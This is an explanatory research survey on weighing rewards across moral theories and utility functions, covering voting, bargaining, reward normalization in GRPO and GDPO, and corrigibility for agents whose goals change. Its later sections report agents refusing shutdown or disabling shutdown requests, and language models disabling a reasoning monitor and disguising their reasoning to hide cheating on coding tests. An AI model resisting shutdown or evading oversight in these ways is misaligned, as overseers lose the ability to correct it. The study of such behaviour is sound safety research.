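In 2020, Jennifer Rose Carr proposed avoiding comparisons between theories by having a person divide their credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option really is, rather than among theories. They multiply each possible value by the credence that it is correct and add up the results. Someone who is 80% confident that eating fish has a choiceworthiness of 5 and 20% confident that it is −10 gets an expected value of 2. Both values are guesses about the same quantity, so the person can average them without comparing theories.

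Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that Carr's proposal still leaves us with the problem of justifying comparisons of value, which doesn't arise only between theories. In the fish example, we need a reason to set −10 against 5, when −1 would favour eating fish more strongly and −1,000 would rule it out. Guesses about a hill's height don't have this problem because a metre means the same in each guess. Aboodi does think people can use Carr's method, and suggests how.

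*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* also considers the possibility that some theories only rank options, without any information about how much better one is than another. Such a theory has no unit for an exchange rate to convert. The paper gives a reason to doubt that such a theory is credible. A mere ranking can place giving $4,999 to the Against Malaria Foundation below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it can't represent the bombing as much worse.

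It proposes representing vague theories with a range of numbers, just as we give Chile's latitude as 17 to 56 degrees south. If a theory gives only a ranking, the range has no limits. The decision rules that still work then forbid little except options that another option matches or beats on every assignment of numbers.

### Following a favourite theory

The simplest way to avoid exchange rates is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence, an approach known as My Favourite Theory. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) defends this approach against a common objection, then raises a new one.

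The common objection is that it ignores what is at stake. Suppose a person finds u slightly more likely than v and has two options:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory selects up, although this gains only 1 under u and loses 3 under v. Gustafsson replies that the objection assumes an exchange rate between u and v. Without one, we can't say that a loss of 3 under v is larger than a gain of 1 under u.

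His own objection doesn't require such a comparison. Suppose the person gives each theory a credence of 1/2, and is about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6. They will face the choice above if the argument supports u, and the same choice with the two columns swapped if it supports v. Someone who follows their favourite theory will go up in both cases.

If u is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting u. The plan of always going up is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under u, while always going down is worth 4. The columns are mirror images, so the figures under v are the same. The person can know in advance that their plan is worse whichever theory is true. The link between the argument and the choice may look contrived, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated case without it.

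He extends the objection to several other methods, including variance normalization. The objection applies to a narrow rule, which sets a new unit for each decision, because with only two options the person always follows the theory with the higher credence and so goes up both times. A broad rule avoids the mistake here, because u and v have the same spread overall and going down has the higher total.

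My Favourite Theory also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone is 10% sure of utilitarianism and 90% sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions that differ in how much more. Each version gets 9%, so utilitarianism is their favourite theory. Gustafsson answers that if this seems wrong because the ten versions belong together, we must have some principled way of grouping theories, which we can use to count the ten as one.

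### Voting

A person can also treat theories as voters. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, has a chapter on this analogy for theories that only rank options. One voting method, the Borda rule, gives an option a point for each alternative it beats in a theory's ranking, and we can weight the points by our credence in that theory.

An example from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows what the method loses. Ten giraffes are trapped in Shaft A of a mine and twenty canaries in Shaft B, and both shafts are flooding. Somebody can block one shaft and save all the animals in it, but those in the other will die. If they block neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If they partially block both, every animal dies. The person thinks two views are equally likely to be right: Peter Singer's, on which giraffes and canaries count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary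 in this example counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 for blocking neither, which doesn't match the number of survivors, but the rankings are the same.

Blocking neither seems a good compromise, because it is nearly the best option under both views. It also has the highest expected choiceworthiness as long as one unit of Kagan's scale is worth between half a unit and eight units of Singer's. But the Borda rule uses only the rankings, and it gives the first three options 4 points each. Suppose we add a fifth option, blocking Shaft A and losing a shovel, which is slightly worse than blocking Shaft A under both views. Blocking Shaft A then gets 6 points, and the other two get 5 each. So voting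 removes the need for a common unit, but adding an option that nobody would choose can still change the result.

### Bargaining

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they say some large donors already seem to do this.

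Proportional division doesn't work when the choice can't be divided. Someone with a 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley must either push him or not. Proportional division can also waste money. If Jane is torn between wanting more people to exist and wanting fewer, she could give half of her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets would be better according to both of her theories.

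Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree to. In Jane's case, they would settle on malaria nets. In the mine case, the two representatives would kill all the animals if each used half of the bricks, so both have a reason to compromise.

Such an agreement needs no exchange rate if it follows John Nash's bargaining rule, which is standard in economics. The rule measures each party's gain over what would happen without a deal, and selects the option with the highest product of gains. If the animals all die without a deal, blocking either shaft gives a product of 100 and blocking neither gives 162. Multiplying Kagan's scale by a thousand would multiply all three products by a thousand without changing their order.

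The rule can also give Jane a proportional division. Suppose her credence in the deworming theory is 0.7 and that under each theory twice as much money does twice as much good. If we raise each gain to the power of the credence, she chooses the share x for deworming that maximises

x^0.7 × (1 − x)^0.3,

which is highest at x = 0.7. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would instead give everything to one charity, and the exchange rate would determine which.

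Bargaining requires a default, the outcome if there is no deal, instead of an exchange rate. If 40% of Jane's money will go to the soup kitchen without a deal, the two representatives bargain over the remaining 60%, and deworming gets 42% of the total. A person who is uncertain between moral theories has no obvious default, because theories don't own anything they could keep if bargaining failed.

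Kaczmarek and colleagues add that, in a series of choices, it seems right to give priority in each choice to the theory under which that choice has higher stakes than the other choices do. This compares the stakes of different choices under one theory, so it needs no shared unit. It may also answer Gustafsson's objection. Representatives who met before the person read the new argument would both prefer the plan of always going down, as long as the person kept to the agreement afterwards.

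### How far the parallel with compensation goes

An exactly compensated agent behaves much like a person who acts only on their favourite moral theory, the one they find most credible. The agent acts only on u before the change and only on v after it, as the person might switch theories after a new argument reverses their credences. Multiplying v by a thousand doesn't change how either behaves.

Gustafsson's objection also applies to the agent. Suppose that before the change it could give up one paperclip to make 200 extra staples possible later. It refuses, because its plans ignore staples. After the change, it could give up one staple to produce 200 paperclips, and it refuses again. Accepting both trades would have produced 199 more of each.

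Such a plan is a mistake for an uncertain person, because they lose no matter which theory is true. The agent's designers, however, may choose to accept the agent's loss. If they made the agent value staples before the change, it might accept the first offer, but it would also have a reason to influence whether and when the change happened.

The two cases also differ because a moral theory may be true or false. A person who is uncertain between theories has a reason to find out which one is true, and can use their credences to decide how much weight each should have. When designers replace an agent's goal of making paperclips with one of making staples, the old utility function was still a correct description of what the agent preferred. The designers therefore have no such probability to use when they weigh the old goal against the new one.

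This undermines the equal-say argument for a change of goals. The uncertain person wants to be neutral because any of the theories might be true, but the designers want the new goal to have full control after the change. Equal say is more relevant to an agent that is unsure whether its designers want paperclips or staples, because one of these is the right answer. In the earlier example, that agent made staples whenever the probability that its designers wanted them was above 1/11, and equal say would raise this threshold to 1/2.

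The objection that some theories have more at stake also doesn't apply to a staple-maker. There may be a fact about whether more is at stake when animals matter, which a normalization rule could get wrong, but a staple-maker's scale factor k doesn't represent any such fact. The complaint about counting options, however, becomes more serious. A person can't easily choose their prior, but a machine's designers would have to write one for it, and could pick whichever produced the rate they wanted.

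Shared values can fix a rate for machines too. If an injury to a worker is as bad as losing 100 paperclips under u and 50 staples under v, treating the injury as equally bad under both makes a staple worth two paperclips. Designers who want to add the two functions could include such a term in both. An exactly compensated agent does not need the rate, but the designers might use bargaining to recover the 199 paperclips and 199 staples that it loses. By default, the change would happen and the agent would refuse both offers. The agreement would have to bind the agent after the change, when it no longer cares about paperclips. The designers would also have to stop it from setting up a worse default before the change, since an agent that could threaten the future supply of staples would get better terms for paperclips.

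## Experiments on reward scale in trained agents

The agents discussed so far know their utility functions and compute the best plan exactly. An agent trained by reinforcement learning must find a good plan by trial and error, and the size of a reward affects how it learns as well as which plan is best. Researchers have measured this in agents that optimize several reward functions at once, and in a few small agents built to accept a new goal.

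### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, where X varies from 1 to 10. If the agent reaches a switch in time, the trolley takes a side track and hits one person instead. The agent divides its credence between utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes.

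| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Use the switch | −1 | −1 |

One agent maximised expected choiceworthiness, the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. With five people on the track, such an agent should use the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/5. Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied the deontological scores by ten, which leaves deontology's preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 5/7. The trained agent's choices changed substantially. An agent that used the variance rule made the same choices on either scale.

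Their version of the variance rule averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets, instead of setting a new unit for each decision. A decision about ten people therefore counts for more than a decision about two, and the agent used the switch more readily as X rose.

An option the agent never chose could still change its behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never took it, but in many cases it now did nothing where it had previously used the switch. A simplified version with a single choice and ten people on the track shows why. Without the doomsday action, the two outcomes are 2 standard deviations apart under both theories, so the agent follows the theory in which it has more credence. Adding the action reduces the gap to 0.06 standard deviations under utilitarianism and 0.22 under deontology,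 so the agent uses the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.77. Designers could delete any option that every theory rejects, but they would have to put it back if a theory with even a tiny credence favoured it.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a budget of votes to use for or against actions. A separate network casts the votes for each theory, and the networks are trained against each other. The doomsday action did not change this agent's behaviour. But when there was only one decision, each network used its whole budget on the action its theory ranked highest, so the more credible theory won regardless of the stakes. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on one budget, the networks saved some votes for the second if the stakes in the first were low.

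Nash voting also led the agent to miss compromises. In another problem, the agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 under utilitarianism, −4 under deontology), divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing (−X and 0). With equal credences and X at 10, diverting the trolley has the highest total whenever one unit of deontology counts for between 1/3 and 8 units of utilitarianism. Under the variance rule, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were similar, but under Nash voting it almost never did.

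A two-step problem showed that each theory's forecasts must be realistic about the agent's later actions. To push the large man, the agent must first lie to a guard. Lying without pushing is bad under deontology and saves nobody, yet agents trained with ordinary Q-learning often did this. Q-learning calculated the utilitarian forecast as if utilitarianism would also control the next step, which made lying look valuable, but deontology then won the vote on pushing. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by basing forecasts on the action the whole agent would take next. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward relies on the same kind of forecast.

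Averaging over the situations the agent meets also makes the unit depend on the agent's behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case where each of two actions leads to situations that give more weight to the theory favouring the other action, so their algorithm would switch between the two forever. This didn't happen in their experiments. However, they ran each variant only once, and where training was unstable they chose the result that seemed to them closest to an equilibrium, so the experiments illustrate how the rules behave but don't measure how reliably an agent learns them.

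### One agent for 57 games

Unequal reward scales were already a practical problem for agents trained on video games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. The running average of its returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling.

This agent plays one game at a time, so it never has to give up points in one game to gain them in another. If it could learn every game perfectly, multiplying the points in Bowling by a hundred would not change how it plays. But the games share one neural network, and the size of each training update is proportional to the returns, so games with large scores dominate the learning.

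PopArt keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns for each game and uses them to rescale the updates. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer of the network so that the network's predictions in the game's original points stay the same. Hessel and colleagues compared agents with and without PopArt on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. The table gives the median score over the 57 games.

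| Rewards during training | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Original points | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |

Clipping limits the size of each reward, which helps the ordinary agent but changes its goal. If no reward is negative, the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly. An agent using PopArt without clipping did almost as well as the ordinary agent with clipping.

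PopArt also gives the network a separate prediction for each game, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers trained an agent with separate predictions but no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the rescaling accounts for the gain. Their measure of success is also a normalization rule, similar to the mean-to-best rule but with a human player in place of the best policy.

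### Adding rewards before or after normalizing them

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question. The training program normalizes each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalizing.

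Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They normalize each reward within the group, add the results, and rescale the totals across all the questions in a batch. One of their tasks trains a model to use software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for the correct tool call and a reward of 0 or 1 for the correct format. Suppose the model writes two answers:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
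|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong call, right format | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |

Adding the two rewards before normalizing favours the correct call, because the correctness reward has a range six times as large as the format reward. If each reward is normalized before they are added, the result is a tie. GDPO is the variance rule with the model's own answers as the set of options, and when there are two options, this rule gives both rewards equal influence.

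The unit of reward therefore changes from question to question. If 8 of 16 answers pass a test, passing is worth about 1.9 standard deviations more than failing. If only one passes, it is worth 4 standard deviations more. A reward that the model rarely earns counts about twice as much as one it earns half the time, even though the developers scored both as 0 or 1.

Adding rewards before normalizing them also hides differences between answers. If one answer fails two tests, the normalized results are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer passes one test or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer passes both, so the better answer has a stronger effect on training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, notes that when rewards are added first and one rises as another falls, the total hardly varies, and dividing by its tiny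 standard deviation turns noise into large updates.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that adding rewards before normalizing them favours those with high variance, and proposed normalizing each reward separately. It reports that this avoided reward hacking in translation and instruction-following tasks. Liu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. In the table, AIME is a hard mathematics competition, and an answer is too long if it exceeds 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

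| Model and measure | Before training | Add first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
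| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five training runs. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy in mathematics. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all fifteen.

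These gains could come from better units or from keeping different combinations of rewards apart. *Two is better than one* (2026) tests the order more directly by training a small language model on two rewards, either adding them before normalizing or normalizing them before adding, with the prompts, random seeds and everything else held the same. Adding first reduced the influence of the less variable reward in proportion to the ratio of the two standard deviations. Scores fell substantially on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and consistently on two other tests.

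### When changing a weight does little

Developers can also multiply each reward by a weight. In the mathematics task, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, expecting the 7B model to produce more long answers and become more accurate. The share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. They attribute this to length being easier to learn than accuracy. The models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps. Once every answer in a group is short enough, the normalized length reward is zero for all of them, so changing its weight has no effect.

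They had more success by giving the length reward only to correct answers. If w is the weight on length, the totals are:

| Answer | Ordinary length reward | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

When w is 1, the ordinary reward gives a wrong short answer the same score as a correct long one. The new reward scores any correct answer above any wrong one, whatever w is. AIME accuracy was 55.4% before training. After training with GDPO, it was 53.1% with the ordinary reward and 57.7% with the new one, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

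The weight w still matters when the model is unsure of the answer. Suppose it would be correct 40% of the time with short reasoning and 60% of the time with long reasoning. If w is 1, short reasoning scores 0.8 and long reasoning scores 0.6. If w is 0.25, short reasoning scores 0.5 and long reasoning still scores 0.6. In the experiments, reducing w from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of long answers, as this example would suggest.

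*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO's normalization still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other's updates. Every normalization rule weights rewards implicitly. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises fixed weights because a weighted sum can give the same total to very different combinations of rewards, and the model can then get stuck on a shortcut even if each reward is valid.

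*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a text-to-speech system, tries assigning each prompt one reward at random. The answers to a prompt are compared only on that reward, so its scale has no effect. The developers still set an exchange rate between rewards when they choose how often to use each one. Over many prompts, the average update is roughly what they would get from a sum of the normalized rewards, weighted by those frequencies.

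### Agents trained to accept an update

Hudson's corrigibility transformation changes the rewards of an agent that would otherwise resist a new goal. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Part of its network predicts the total reward it would get from each action if it refused updates. As soon as the agent chooses an action, it receives the prediction for that action as its reward, plus a bonus if it accepts updates. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward, so it takes the action that is best under its old goal and accepts any update.

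The prediction uses only the old goal, so the scale factor k of the new utility has no effect. Unlike the fixed bonus for the paperclip-maker, Hudson's bonus gives the agent no reason to provoke an update, because the agent gets it for choosing to accept updates, even if none arrives.

Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, the agent gets 32 points for reaching a target and has to cross a tile that requests a shutdown 90% of the time. In the other, it gets 1 point for each fruit it picks, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggers an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. For comparison, Hudson trained ordinary agents, agents with an extra reward for each update they accepted, and agents that could not refuse. The ranges in the table cover different layouts.

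| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Accepted new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6–8% | 5% |
| Small extra reward (2 or 1 points) | 6–8% | 5% |
| Large extra reward (128 or 64 points) | 9% | 74–96% |
| Unable to refuse | 0–2% | 30–65% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89–92% | 95–98% |

The size of the extra reward hardly mattered in the shutdown test. The trained agents usually refused shutdown requests and went on to the target, although a shutdown was worth 128 points and the target only 32. An agent that maximised its reward would have accepted every request, and if it crossed the tile without getting one, it would have stepped back to try again. Hudson's training began with examples in which the agent always refused, so these agents may have had too little experience of the larger reward to learn from it.

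In the fruit test, raising the extra reward from 1 to 64 made a large difference. But the agents with the larger reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for fruit that would trigger an update. Sweetening creates the same incentive for the paperclip-maker. In the shutdown test, the agents that couldn't refuse resisted in 63% to 80% of runs by pressing a button that disabled the requests.

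Hudson used only one size of bonus for the transformation in each test, 8 points for shutdown and 2 for fruit, so the results don't show how much the transformation depends on the bonus's size. In theory any positive bonus is enough, but a very small one might have no effect on a network trained on noisy predictions.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models through instructions alone. The models could pass their coding tests only by cheating, and a monitor that read their reasoning would shut them down if it detected this. When the prompt told them how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When another prompt told them to act as though they would disable it but not actually do so, the rate fell to 1%. This drop mostly shows that the models followed instructions. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to 0.1%, though the prompt asked for this less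 directly. The models received no numerical rewards, so the test provides no evidence about scale.

### Why adding rewards is not compensation

None of these experiments gave a large trained model a compensation term. A language model trained on several rewards receives all of them throughout training, so there is no switch to compensate it for.

GRPO would also remove a compensation term that was the same for every answer in a group. If two answers earn 0 and 1, adding 1,000 to both raises the average by 1,000, and the normalized rewards are still −0.71 and 0.71. The term could affect training only if some answers in the group led to a change of goal and others didn't.

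A trained model may also lack a utility function to compensate. Rewards change the network's parameters, which can produce habits that no simple goal describes. Hudson's shutdown agents, for example, passed up 128 points they could have had by accepting. Hudson argues that the transformation should still help with such models, because training never rewards them for giving something up to avoid an update. Exact compensation also requires a forecast of both utilities. GRPO lacks the separate network that many other methods use to predict rewards, so designers would have to add one.

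Even with an accurate forecast, k could affect how well an agent learns. Exact compensation makes the paperclip-maker's average score 1000 whatever k is, but an agent trained by trial and error learns from individual scores. Suppose its output of staples varies by about 50 from one trial to the next. If k is 10, its score varies by about 500, and it would need 10,000 trials to bring the standard error of its average down to 5 units. If k is 0.01, its score varies by about half a unit. With the larger k, the agent might be slow to learn that resisting the switch wastes 5 paperclips, or might learn to resist because of a few lucky trials.
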